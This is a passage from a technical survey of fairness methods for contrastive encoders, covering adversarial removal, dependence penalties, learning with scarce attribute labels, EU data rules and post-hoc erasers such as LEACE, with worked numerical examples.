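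Qi and colleagues prove that SoFCLR gets close to a stationary point of the combined objective, evaluated with the best adversary for each encoder. The objective is locally flat at such a point, but the point need not be the global optimum, and embeddings there may still leak gender. SoFCLR brings the average squared length of the gradient below ε² in a number of steps that grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes sixteen times as many steps. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a batch of examples, has the same rate on a single non-convex loss. The main special condition is that, for any encoder, the adversary's gradient must point at least somewhat towards a best adversary, which holds for very wide networks.

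In the main test, Qi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CelebA embeddings to predict the label "attractive", with gender as the sensitive attribute. SogCLR is the same contrastive method without the adversary. The middle column adds a conditional contrastive loss, with same-gender negatives, to SimCLR. Lower values are fairer:

| Measure | SogCLR | SimCLR with conditional loss | SoFCLR |
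|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| Equalised odds gap (points) | 25.4 | 22.2 | 14.9 |
| Equal opportunity gap (points) | 18.7 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| Demographic parity gap (points) | 44.5 | 39.6 | 36.5 |
| Within-group AUC gap | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Between-group AUC gap | 0.266 | 0.315 | 0.159 |
| Group AUC gap | 0.317 | 0.306 | 0.257 |
| Wasserstein distance between scores | 0.243 | 0.214 | 0.140 |
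| KL divergence between scores | 0.806 | 0.641 | 0.474 |

Equal opportunity compares only true-positive rates. The AUC measures compare how well the classifier's scores rank people within and between the groups, and the measures in the last two rows show how far apart the men's and women's scores are. SoFCLR improved on all eight measures, but its accuracy was about half a point lower.

These measures describe decisions, but the parity gap also gives a lower bound on leakage. The gap can't exceed 2b − 1, where b is the best attacker's balanced accuracy, so a gap of 36.5 points means that b is at least (1 + 0.365)/2 = 68%. For SogCLR, the lower bound is 72%.

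On UTKFace, where the task was to predict gender, SoFCLR had smaller equalised odds gaps than SogCLR, at 15.4 points compared with 17.8 for age and 13.0 compared with 16.6 for ethnicity. The ethnicity results need some caution because three methods have the same Wasserstein distance and the same KL divergence to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. An encoder trained on CelebA with youth labels also gave fairer gender classifiers on UTKFace, with an equalised odds gap for age of 4.5 points compared with 6.3.

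### SimCLR speaker embeddings

*Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* trained a contrastive encoder against adversaries, then trained new probes, as Elazar and Goldberg recommend. The data were volunteers' English recordings from Mozilla Common Voice. After filtering, they covered 11,209 speakers, with separate speakers for training, validation and testing. The two views of a recording were random six-second crops with added noise and changes in volume. Three adversaries predicted gender, age (three groups) and accent (five groups), each through its own reversal layer and all with the same λ.

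| λ | Verification AUC | Equal error rate | Gender, linear probe | Gender, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.868 | 20.2% | 0.897 | 0.910 |
| 0.2 | 0.830 | 23.8% | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.775 | 29.2% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.743 | 31.1% | 0.854 | 0.777 |
| 2 | 0.734 | 32.1% | 0.809 | 0.765 |
| 5 | 0.621 | 40.1% | 0.675 | 0.700 |

This report omits the gender results for λ = 0.2 and 0.5 because the published rows repeat the validation and test rows of the encoder without an adversary, including the confidence intervals, so they can't be results for those settings. The starting AUC is also uncertain because the paper's discussion gives a different value, 0.82.

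At λ = 5 the probes still scored 0.67 and 0.70, but these are raw accuracies, and about 80% of the speakers are male, so always answering "male" would score 0.80. If the test set has the same proportions, a probe could score 0.67 by ignoring the embedding and answering "male" at random 78% of the time. A probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.67 could get the same score.

Age and accent have the same problem. The nonlinear probe's accuracy for age was 0.45 without an adversary and 0.47 at λ = 5, both below the 0.56 it would get by always answering "young". The paper concludes that reversal had little effect on these two attributes. That may be right, but the accuracies don't show how much the embeddings leaked in the first place.

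At λ = 5, the encoder's AUC for speaker verification fell to 0.621, which is worse than a perfect gender detector would achieve if the pairs of different speakers were random. The detector could reject the 32% of those pairs that consist of a man and a woman, which would give it an AUC of 0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66.

The paper also tested a "causal bottleneck", which uses linear projections to split the embedding in two. One part, of 32 to 100 numbers, learns to predict the attributes. The other, the residual, is used for verification and is trained with adversaries and a penalty on its covariance with the first part. Verification AUC ranged from 0.39 to 0.63, near chance, and gender probes on the residual scored between 0.58 and 0.70. The paper calls this the most successful strategy for reducing leakage, but the best bottleneck for verification had an AUC of 0.625 and a gender score of 0.65,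 hardly different from the plain adversary at λ = 5.

A second test used recordings of 1,024 speakers from the audio company Sonos. The linear probe's gender accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.62 at λ = 0.2 and to 0.53 at λ = 5, while verification AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.64 and then 0.56. The nonlinear probe scored exactly 0.5343 in every run at every λ. It most likely predicted the same gender for every speaker, so its results don't show whether nonlinear leakage remained.

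### Penalties without an adversary

An engineer can avoid training an adversary by penalizing the dependence between h and A, computed directly from each batch. The simplest penalty is the squared covariance between A and each number in the embedding. With two groups, it is zero exactly when their average embeddings match. Matching the averages prevents logistic regression from recovering A, but a nonlinear probe may still recover it because the groups can differ in other ways, such as spread.

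The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) can detect those differences too. For a batch of n people, let K hold the similarity of every pair of embeddings and L the similarity of every pair of attribute values. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(KCLC)}{(n-1)^2},\qquad C=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$$

where multiplying by C subtracts row and column averages. HSIC is large when people with similar embeddings tend to have similar attributes.

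Take two women with embeddings −1 and 1 and two men with embeddings 0 and 0. Let the similarity of two embeddings be exp(−(h − h′)²), a Gaussian kernel, and let L be 1 for people of the same gender and 0 otherwise. In the order woman, woman, man, man, and rounded to two decimals,

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.02&0.37&0.37\\0.02&1&0.37&0.37\\0.37&0.37&1&1\\0.37&0.37&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad CLC=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

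The trace is half the total similarity within genders minus half the total between genders, or (6.04 − 2.94)/2 = 1.55. Dividing by 9 gives an HSIC of 0.17. If the men's embeddings were also −1 and 1, HSIC would be 0.

With a linear kernel, h × h′, instead of the Gaussian one, HSIC is 0 because both groups average zero and the positive and negative entries cancel, although anyone can still see which two people are the women. Linear HSIC therefore misses the same kind of dependence as the covariance penalty. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) uses the linear version as a baseline because a Gaussian one would need further approximations on its data. It also points out that a dependence penalty is not necessarily the parity criterion people care about.

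With Gaussian kernels and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if h and A are independent. In a batch, its value depends on the kernel's width. If the kernel is so narrow that each embedding resembles only itself, K is the identity matrix and the penalty is a constant, which gives the encoder no gradient. If the kernel is very wide, the penalty detects mainly linear dependence. Small differences are also hard to detect in small batches, especially for a group with only two or three members in the batch.

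The penalty's effect depends on which layer it is applied to. The HSIC method in *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, penalises a classifier's predictions. This makes those predictions less dependent on the sensitive attribute, but the embedding can still leak it. If the embeddings will be released, the penalty should be applied to the embedding h.

For a continuous attribute such as age, *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) penalises the largest correlation that any function of the embedding can have with any function of age. This correlation is zero only when the embedding and age are independent. However, the method uses neural networks to search for the two functions, and they may miss the best ones. The penalty can then underestimate how strongly the embedding depends on age, just as a weak adversary can.

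Mutual information has the same difficulty. An adversary's loss gives a lower bound on it, and pushing down a lower bound doesn't push down the true value. An upper bound would be safer. If the encoder adds noise to its output, then for any fixed distribution q,

$$I(h;A)\le I(h;x)\le\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(h\mid x)\,\|\,q(h)\big)\big]$$

If the two groups are the same size, no classifier's parity gap can exceed √(2I), where I is the mutual information I(h; A) in nats. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.10 therefore requires a bound of 0.005 nats. But this particular bound limits all the information in the embedding, and identifying one example out of 256 takes about 5.5 nats, so the encoder would be useless.

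Splitting the features, as the speaker study's bottleneck does, puts the attribute in one part so that the other part doesn't need to carry it. *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain* (2018) uses HSIC to make the part it keeps less dependent on the attribute and the part it discards more dependent on it. A penalty between the two parts helps only with information that the attribute part has captured. If that part learns pitch but not intonation, intonation can stay in the other part and reveal gender. A covariance penalty can also miss nonlinear relationships between the parts.

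### FairASR and FairSSL

Kim, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FairASR*, replaced the classifier in the adversary with a second contrastive loss. FairASR pretrains a speech encoder with

$$L=L_{\text{InfoNCE}}+\lambda L_{\text{group}}$$

where L_group is a supervised contrastive loss whose positives are all recordings from the anchor's demographic group. It reaches the encoder through a reversal layer. The projection head therefore learns to gather each group together, while the encoder learns to prevent it. The encoder started from weights trained with transcripts, and Kim and colleagues afterwards fine-tuned it for transcription without the adversary.

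The fairness measure was the difference between the highest and lowest group word error rates, divided by the highest. At λ = 0.1, this relative gap was smaller than with InfoNCE alone for all five attributes. It fell from 53.3% to 48.9% for ethnicity and from 16.7% to 12.2% for first language, but only from 33.6% to 32.9% for gender.

However, error rates rose for 16 of the 18 groups. Women's rose from 5.31% to 5.68% and men's from 8.00% to 8.47%, so the difference between them grew from 2.69 to 2.79 points even as the relative gap shrank. The ethnicity gap narrowed because the error rate for Hispanic speakers, the best-served group, rose from 4.14% to 4.86%. The rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, rose from 8.87% to 9.52%. OpenAI's Whisper made fewer errors than FairASR for both men and women, but it is less fair when measured by the relative gap, which was 51.2%.

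Kim and colleagues' evidence about the embeddings is a two-dimensional plot in which the groups overlap more, but this can't rule out leakage in other directions. Their test recordings also came from the same collection as the training data, so they don't show whether the method works on other data. *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) found that the method that was fairest on data like its training data did worst on data from elsewhere.

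Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues (2026), in *FairSSL*, dropped both the adversary and the negatives. Their method handles pairs of data types, such as sound and video of the same person, and builds on an existing loss called VICReg:

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i'-z_i''\rVert^2+\mu\,[V(z')+V(z'')]+\nu\,[C(z')+C(z'')]$$

The first term pulls matching embeddings together. V penalises any number in the embedding that varies too little, which stops the encoder from giving every example the same output. C penalises correlations between different numbers in the embedding. C is not a fairness penalty, because the sensitive attribute appears nowhere in this loss. One number in the embedding could encode gender and still be uncorrelated with the others.

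Any effect on gender information must come from how FairSSL pairs its data. It cuts long recordings into segments and compares the average for one data type with each segment of the other. Version M1 pairs segments from the same person. M2 pairs everyone in the batch with everyone else, which penalises stable differences between people, including those related to gender. Minimising this penalty completely would give everyone the same average embedding, which would also remove information about the diagnosis. M3 pairs only people with the same diagnosis, so it needs task labels, and M4 alternates between M2 and M3.

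On D-Vlog, a set of 961 video diaries used to detect depression, the ratio of positive predictions between the sexes was 1.41 with VICReg and 0.74 with M2, where 1 means parity. The ratio of true-positive rates improved from 3.13 to 1.19. But accuracy was only 57% with VICReg and 59% with M2, while always predicting the more common class would score 58% on the test set. Both classifiers had learned almost nothing, which limits what these ratios can show about fairness.

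Chest X-rays paired with reports are a better test. On these, the ratio of positive predictions between the sexes was 1.08 with VICReg and 1.02 with M3, while accuracy fell from 74% to 73%. For race, the ratio of true-positive rates stayed between 0.25 and 0.27 in every version Cheong and colleagues used. Their theory bounds the difference between groups only for linear classifiers, so a nonlinear probe could still find the attribute.

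### Choosing λ

A value of λ can't be copied from one paper to another. SoFCLR multiplies its contrastive loss by the temperature, for instance, which changes what a given weight on the adversary means. The engineer has to train several encoders and draw a trade-off curve:

1. Set a limit on leakage and a minimum for task performance before training.
2. Train encoders at λ = 0 and at several values spaced by factors of two or three, with more than one random seed each.
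3. Freeze each encoder, train new linear and nonlinear probes, and record the higher balanced accuracy. Ignore the adversary's own score.
4. Plot leakage against task performance and discard any encoder that another one beats on both.
5. Among those within both limits, take the one with the best task performance, then confirm its scores on people not used for the choice.

In the speaker results, the trade-off between gender accuracy and verification AUC changes with λ, so the whole curve is worth plotting. Using the better probe at each setting, moving from no adversary to λ = 1 lowered gender accuracy by 5.6 points and AUC by 12.5. Moving from λ = 1 to 2 lowered gender accuracy by a further 4.5 points but AUC by only 0.9. Moving from 2 to 5 lowered them by 10.9 and 11.3 points. Anyone who accepts the loss in AUC at λ = 1 therefore has good reason to go on to 2, although the curve might look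 different with balanced accuracy.

Increasing the adversary's weight λ doesn't always reduce leakage. In Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment experiment, the attacker's accuracy for race rose from 56.0% at λ = 1 to 60.2% at λ = 3. An engineer therefore can't assume that an untested λ is acceptable just because the values on either side of it are.

A poor trade-off curve may be due to the training method or the data. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) estimates a near-optimal curve without an adversary, using a dependence measure related to HSIC that allows a closed-form solution. If an adversarial encoder falls well short of that curve, another method may do better. If it lies close to the curve but still fails to meet one of the limits, the engineer has to relax a limit or restrict who receives the embeddings.

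## Working with few or no attribute labels

Most of the removal methods described so far require labels for each person's gender, age or race. Choosing same-gender negatives requires knowing the gender of everyone in the batch, and so does pairing each woman with a man from her cluster. SoFCLR's adversary, though, needed gender labels for only 5% of the images. But photographs and recordings gathered for pretraining usually have no such labels.

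Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, give two reasons why attribute labels are often scarce. People have to label images by hand, which is expensive, and privacy law can require consent and limit how long a company keeps the labels. *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics* (2024) notes that US lenders may not even ask applicants about their race or sex, with some exceptions. Ni, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, observe that demographic data are becoming harder to obtain as concern about privacy grows.

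### What EU law allows

EU data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, health, religious beliefs and sexual orientation (list reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*). Gender and age are not among them, so the ordinary rules for personal data apply.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, originally let developers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and those that develop or use other AI systems and models. In principle, a team pretraining a general-purpose encoder can therefore rely on it.

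The processing must be strictly necessary. Outside high-risk development, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Six further conditions apply in every case:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
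- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have sufficed.

Under these conditions, a company will struggle to justify collecting race labels if a method that doesn't need them would correct the bias just as well. It probably can't publish the labels, and once it deletes them, it can't use them to probe a fine-tuned version of the encoder. Predicting people's race from their photographs doesn't obviously avoid the rules, since the predictions are also data about race.

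### Predicting the missing labels

When only some people have group labels, training on those people alone discards most of the data. On the UTKFace photographs, Jung and colleagues found that a classifier trained with a fairness penalty on the labelled 10% had a larger gap between groups than an ordinary classifier trained on everyone. The usual alternative is to train a second classifier on the labelled people and use it to predict everyone else's group, producing what are called pseudo-labels.

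Wrong pseudo-labels distort any measurement that uses them. Suppose a company selects 60% of men and 40% of women, the two groups are equally large, and 10% of the gender labels are wrong at random. The people labelled as men are then 90% men and 10% women, so their selection rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The rate for people labelled as women is 0.42. The true gap of 0.20 appears as 0.16. For two equal groups and a share ε of random errors,

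$$\text{apparent gap}=(1-2\varepsilon)\times\text{true gap}$$

An auditor who knows ε can undo this by dividing by 1 − 2ε. The distortion is worse for unequal groups. With an 80/20 split and the same 10% error rate, 31% of the people labelled as the minority belong to the majority, and a gap of 0.20 appears as 0.13.

Real errors are rarely random, because a classifier tends to be wrong about people who look unlike most of their group. Suppose a company selects 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 0.20, and the classifier mislabels 50 people in each group. Suppose also that the classifier relies on hair length and the company favours short hair. In the extreme case, the 50 women labelled as men were all selected, and the 50 men labelled as women were all rejected. The apparent rates are then 350/500 and 150/500, a gap of 0.40. If the errors fall on rejected women and selected men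 instead, the apparent gap is zero. The labels are 90% correct in both cases, so an auditor can't judge from their accuracy alone how far to trust the result.

Jung and colleagues tested whether the kind of error matters in training. When they replaced their classifier's mistakes with random ones, the gap between groups was much smaller. The comparison is slightly imprecise, because they describe the replacement in two ways, and under one of them some of the replacements would be correct by chance.

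Wrong labels also weaken contrastive methods directly. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a batch of people labelled as women is about 10% men, and an encoder can again use gender to rule out negatives. If the two groups are equal in size, gender is worth 0.33 nats in this batch, compared with 0.69 in a mixed batch and nothing in a correctly labelled one. Labels that are 90% correct therefore remove only about half of the reward for encoding gender.

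The remedy that Jung and colleagues propose is to use a pseudo-label only when the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. Everyone else gets a random label, drawn in proportion to the groups among people with the same task label. A random label carries no information about the person's group, so in effect the uncertain people drop out of the fairness penalty while still helping to train the main task. The table shows what happened on UTKFace as the labelled share shrank. The gap is the largest difference between groups in accuracy on any one class, in percentage points:

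| Labelled share | 100% | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of pseudo-labels | – | 87.9% | 86.1% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| Gap, labelled people only | 24.0 | 26.3 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Gap, all pseudo-labels | 24.0 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 32.8 | 35.8 |
| Gap, random labels when uncertain | 24.0 | 24.5 | 24.3 | 26.3 | 27.3 |

For fairness, plain pseudo-labels were no better than discarding the unlabelled people. Assigning random labels to the uncertain cases kept the gap within about three points of the fully labelled result. With 10% of the labels, this method reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 73.9% for training on the labelled people alone. The gaps varied by a few points between runs, so the small differences in the table mean little.

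These were supervised classifiers. Contrastive pretraining has no task labels, so the program would have to draw the random labels from the overall group proportions. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2023) cites earlier findings that predicted attributes can improve fairness but reduce accuracy more than true attributes do for the same improvement.

### Editing photographs with 5% of the labels

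Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Contrastive Learning with Partially Annotated Sensitive Attributes*, keep pseudo-labels out of the contrastive loss altogether. Their method, FairCL, uses the few labels to train an image editor, which then produces a male and a female version of every photograph. Nobody needs to know the sex of the person in the original. With sex as the attribute, the steps are:

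1. Train a sex classifier and an image editor on the labelled photographs.
2. Let the classifier label the other photographs. Add those it labels with a confidence above 0.9 to the editor's training data.
3. Let the editor change the sex in its training photographs. Add the edits that the classifier recognises with high confidence to the classifier's training data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new photographs pass the threshold.
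5. Generate both versions of every photograph and discard the pairs with low average confidence.
6. Train the encoder on the remaining pairs.

Let z⁰ and z¹ be the projected embeddings of a photograph's two versions. Leaving aside the usual crops and colour shifts, the loss is

$$L=-\sum_{k}\log\frac{\exp(z_k^0\cdot z_k^1/\tau)}{\sum_{l\neq k}\exp(z_k^0\cdot z_l^0/\tau)+\sum_{l\neq k}\exp(z_k^1\cdot z_l^1/\tau)}$$

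The positive is the same person as the anchor but with the other sex, and the negatives are other people of the anchor's sex. This combination penalises encoding sex most strongly.

With 5% of CelebA's sex labels, linear classifiers on the frozen embeddings gave these results, with equalised odds gaps in percentage points:

| Training | Attractive: accuracy | Gap | Big nose: accuracy | Gap | Bags under eyes: accuracy | Gap |
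|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 77.1% | 36.2 | 81.5% | 26.9 | 81.2% | 19.7 |
| Adversary with pseudo-labels | 73.4% | 21.3 | 79.6% | 13.1 | 79.9% | 7.4 |
| FSCL with pseudo-labels | 75.3% | 17.4 | 79.7% | 9.5 | 81.1% | 5.9 |
| FairCL | 75.3% | 16.8 | 80.0% | 8.4 | 80.8% | 4.2 |

The two middle rows use random labels for uncertain cases, as Jung and colleagues recommend. FairCL did about as well as FSCL, the fair supervised contrastive loss, which also had task labels for the 5%. FairCL doesn't need negatives, and in a version built on BYOL, the gap for "attractive" fell from 38.8 to 19.2.

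Zhang and colleagues describe FairCL as robust to the share of data with attribute labels, but they tested only 5% and 10%, on different datasets and attributes. Their experiments don't show how the gap grows as labels become scarcer, or at what point the editor fails. The number of labels may also matter more than the share. Five per cent of CelebA is up to 10,000 faces, whereas 5% of a small hospital collection might be 50 scans.

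A test of the confidence threshold gives some indirect evidence about how well the method tolerates bad edits. The usual threshold removed 20% of the generated pairs and gave a gap of 16.8 for "attractive". When Zhang and colleagues kept every pair, the gap was 20.2, which preserved most of the improvement over SimCLR, and accuracy was higher, at 76.7%.

Like other generators of counterfactual pairs, the editor can change more than the sensitive attribute. In CelebA, more than 80% of the women and under 1% of the men wear lipstick, and the editor sometimes added lipstick when it made a face female. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder then can't learn to recognise lipstick.

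Zhang and colleagues used another editor to change race, with 10,000 UTKFace photographs, 10% of them labelled. In their most unbalanced training set, the gap fell from 13.1 with BYOL to 8.9, and accuracy rose from 86.4% to 89.7%. But they say the racial changes in the edited faces are not very obvious. If so, training on the pairs can't have penalised race very strongly, and some of the gain may have come from the more varied images. Neither experiment included a new probe for sex or race, so it is unknown how much the embeddings still leak.

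### Training without attribute labels

Chai and Wang (2022), in *Self-Supervised Fair Representation Learning without Demographics*, use no attribute labels at all. They try to reduce the largest errors, whoever makes up the affected group. Their method needs a large unlabelled training set and a smaller validation set with task labels. Each training view i gets a weight v_i, and the objective has two levels:

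$$\theta^*(v)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i v_i\,L_{\text{contrastive}}(x_i;\theta),\qquad \min_{v\ge0,\;\omega}\;\ell_{\text{val}}\big(k,\theta^*(v),\omega\big)$$

The inner level minimises the weighted contrastive loss over the encoder's weights θ. The outer level minimises ℓ_val, the average of the k largest classification losses in the validation set, over v and the weights ω of a linear classifier on top of the encoder.

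The contrastive loss would be a poor guide to which people the model serves badly, since it can be high just because a batch contains many false negatives. Chai and Wang therefore take the highest losses from the labelled task.

Solving both levels exactly would mean training an encoder for every candidate v, so at each step the program calculates approximate weights from gradients:

$$u_i=\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla_\theta L_i,\qquad v_i=\frac{2n\max(u_i,0)}{\sum_j\max(u_j,0)}$$

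L_i is the contrastive loss of view i, and the batch holds 2n views. A positive u_i means that a small training step on view i would also lower the worst validation losses. If four views have u values of 3, 1, 0 and −2, their weights are 3, 1, 0 and 0, so the last two don't affect this step. Chai and Wang prove that the validation loss falls steadily until it converges if the gradients are well behaved and the steps are small enough, but they don't prove anything about the gap between groups.

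They tested the method on CelebA, on Adult and on COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants in which the task is to predict reoffending. The last two columns show the gap for TAC, a method that had everyone's task labels and attribute labels, when those labels were for the right attribute and when they were for a different one:

| Data and attribute | Contrastive baseline: accuracy | Gap | Chai and Wang: accuracy | Gap | TAC, right attribute: gap | TAC, other attribute: gap |
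|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 64.0% | 20.6 | 63.7% | 13.3 | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| COMPAS, race | 64.0% | 38.3 | 63.7% | 24.4 | 4.7 | 29.7 |
| Adult, gender | 84.1% | 22.8 | 82.8% | 17.6 | 8.2 | 21.4 |
| Adult, race | 84.1% | 22.3 | 82.8% | 16.5 | 9.1 | 20.7 |
| CelebA, gender | 79.1% | 20.6 | 77.6% | 16.2 | 10.2 | 19.6 |
| CelebA, age | 87.4% | 14.4 | 86.9% | 10.8 | 5.3 | 12.3 |

The method cut the equalised odds gap by between a fifth and just over a third, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.5 points. On COMPAS and Adult, it narrowed the gaps for both attributes without using labels for either. But a method with labels for the right attribute left a much smaller gap every time. Labels for the wrong attribute were less useful than no labels, so it is risky to collect whichever attribute is easiest to get.

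The method also needs many task labels. The labelled validation set held 16% of the data and the unlabelled training set 64%, or one labelled example for every four unlabelled ones. For CelebA, that is about 32,000 labelled photographs.

The approach works only if the examples with the highest losses come largely from the disadvantaged group, and they may not, even when that group has the higher error rate. Suppose a validation set has 800 men with an error rate of 10% and 200 women with an error rate of 20%. The men account for 80 of the 120 errors. Training could then lower the average of the 120 largest losses by correcting 40 of the men's errors and none of the women's. The men's error rate would fall to 5%, and the gap would grow from 10 points to 15.

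Wrong task labels and unreadable images cause the same problem. If a healthy patient is recorded as ill, a correct prediction produces a high loss, so the program gives more weight to training views that help fit the wrong label. This lowers accuracy without helping any group. Chai and Wang leave noisy validation labels to future work.

The objective also contains no penalty for encoding gender. If recognising gender helps the classifier correct its worst errors, the program will favour training views that teach the encoder to recognise it. The method is therefore a way to reduce disparity, but stopping leakage requires a different method.

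### Labels from CLIP

*A Self-Supervised Learning Pipeline for Demographically Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (Ramachandran and Rattani, 2024) replaces human labels with CLIP's predictions. The pipeline starts with about 50 million web photographs of faces and uses CLIP's embeddings to find those most similar to FairFace, a dataset that people assembled and labelled to be demographically balanced. About 200,000 images remain after filtering for quality. CLIP then assigns pseudo-labels for 40 facial attributes by comparing each image with pairs of descriptions, such as a photo of a person with a beard and a photo of a person without one. The encoder trains on the average of 40 supervised contrastive losses, one per attribute.

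On FairFace, linear classifiers predicted gender from the embeddings, and race was the sensitive attribute:

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy for worst group | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 85.7% | 70.5% | 10.4 |
| Supervised, from scratch | 90.3% | 80.2% | 7.2 |
| CLIP pseudo-labels | 91.1% | 84.2% | 6.2 |
| CLIP pseudo-labels, Chai and Wang's weighting | 91.4% | 82.7% | 7.1 |

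Accuracy for the worst-served group was almost 14 points higher than with SimCLR, but the fairness weighting made it slightly worse. Ramachandran and Rattani suggest this happened because their validation labels were CLIP's high-confidence predictions, or because they simplified the weighting to save time.

They call the pipeline fully self-supervised, but it relies on other people's labels, since CLIP was trained on captions and FairFace was annotated by hand. They also acknowledge that CLIP's biases may persist in the new encoder. If CLIP makes more errors on one group, the contrastive loss more often pulls members of that group towards the wrong examples.

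The pipeline doesn't hide gender either. The 40 attributes follow CelebA's list, which includes sex, so one of the losses trains the encoder to group people by sex. On CelebA, a classifier for "attractive" trained on the embeddings had a demographic parity gap of 42.5 points between men and women. By the earlier bound, the best attacker could identify gender with a balanced accuracy of at least 71%.

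To remove gender, an engineer could train an adversary on CLIP's gender labels or use them to choose negatives. The final probe should still use true labels from real people, because a probe tested on CLIP's labels measures how well the embedding predicts those labels, including the wrong ones. A small set of true labels is therefore often more useful for testing than for training.

None of these methods can remove an attribute that nobody has named. FairCL needs labelled examples of the attribute, and CLIP needs a description of it in words. Chai and Wang's method needs neither, but even if every group had the same error rate, an embedding trained with it could still reveal a person's religion or regional origin. Clustering can find groups that nobody has named, but *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics* warns that the clusters may correspond to race when the engineer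 was concerned about gender.

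## Erasing the attribute from a finished encoder

Most people who use a contrastive encoder download it and can't retrain it, because they lack the original data or the computing power. They can still change the embeddings before using them or passing them on. An eraser is a function r that turns each embedding h into a new one, r(h). Fitting r requires embeddings from a sample of people whose values of the attribute A are known. Most erasers then work on new people without their labels, and they work however the encoder was trained.

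### Removing the difference between averages

The simplest eraser removes a single direction. Let d be the women's average embedding minus the men's. Mean projection subtracts each embedding's component along d:

$$r(h)=h-d\,\frac{d^{\top}h}{d^{\top}d}$$

Afterwards both groups have the same average embedding, so logistic regression can predict the group no better with the embedding than without it. A linear score averaged over a group equals the score of the group's average embedding, so the two groups also have the same average score. With a convex loss such as log loss, any spread around that average can only increase the loss. *LEACE* (2023) proves the converse, that if no linear predictor beats a constant one under any convex loss, the groups' average embeddings must be equal.

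Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is an older and more laborious method. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed these steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the embeddings.
2. Remove from every embedding the direction that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing.

In word embeddings, words such as "nurse" lean towards "she". After 35 rounds of projection, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling female-leaning from male-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) later found that one mean projection protected about as well against linear classifiers and changed the similarities between other words less.

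LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) equalises the averages while changing the embeddings as little as possible. Let μ be the overall average embedding, Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and Σ_{hA} their covariance with the attribute. The formula is

$$r(h)=h-W^{+}PW(h-\mu),\qquad W=(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$$

The superscript + marks a pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists. Multiplying by W whitens the embedding, which means that it gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations between directions. P keeps only the part that covaries with the attribute (it projects onto the columns of WΣ_{hA}), and W⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from h. With two groups, the formula simplifies to

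$$r(h)=h-d\,\frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{+}(h-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{+}d}$$

LEACE and mean projection therefore both subtract a multiple of d, and differ only in how large a multiple.

An example from *LEACE*, with gender as the attribute, shows the difference. Four people each have an embedding of two numbers. The first number is 1 or −1 and is unrelated to gender. The second is the first plus 1 for women and the first minus 1 for men.

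| Person | Original | Mean projection | One round of INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Man | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Woman | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Man | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

The women's average is (0, 1) and the men's is (0, −1), so d points along the second number, and mean projection sets that number to zero. LEACE subtracts only the part of the second number that can't be predicted from the first, which is 1 for women and −1 for men. The average squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE. Both methods give each woman the same embedding as one of the men.

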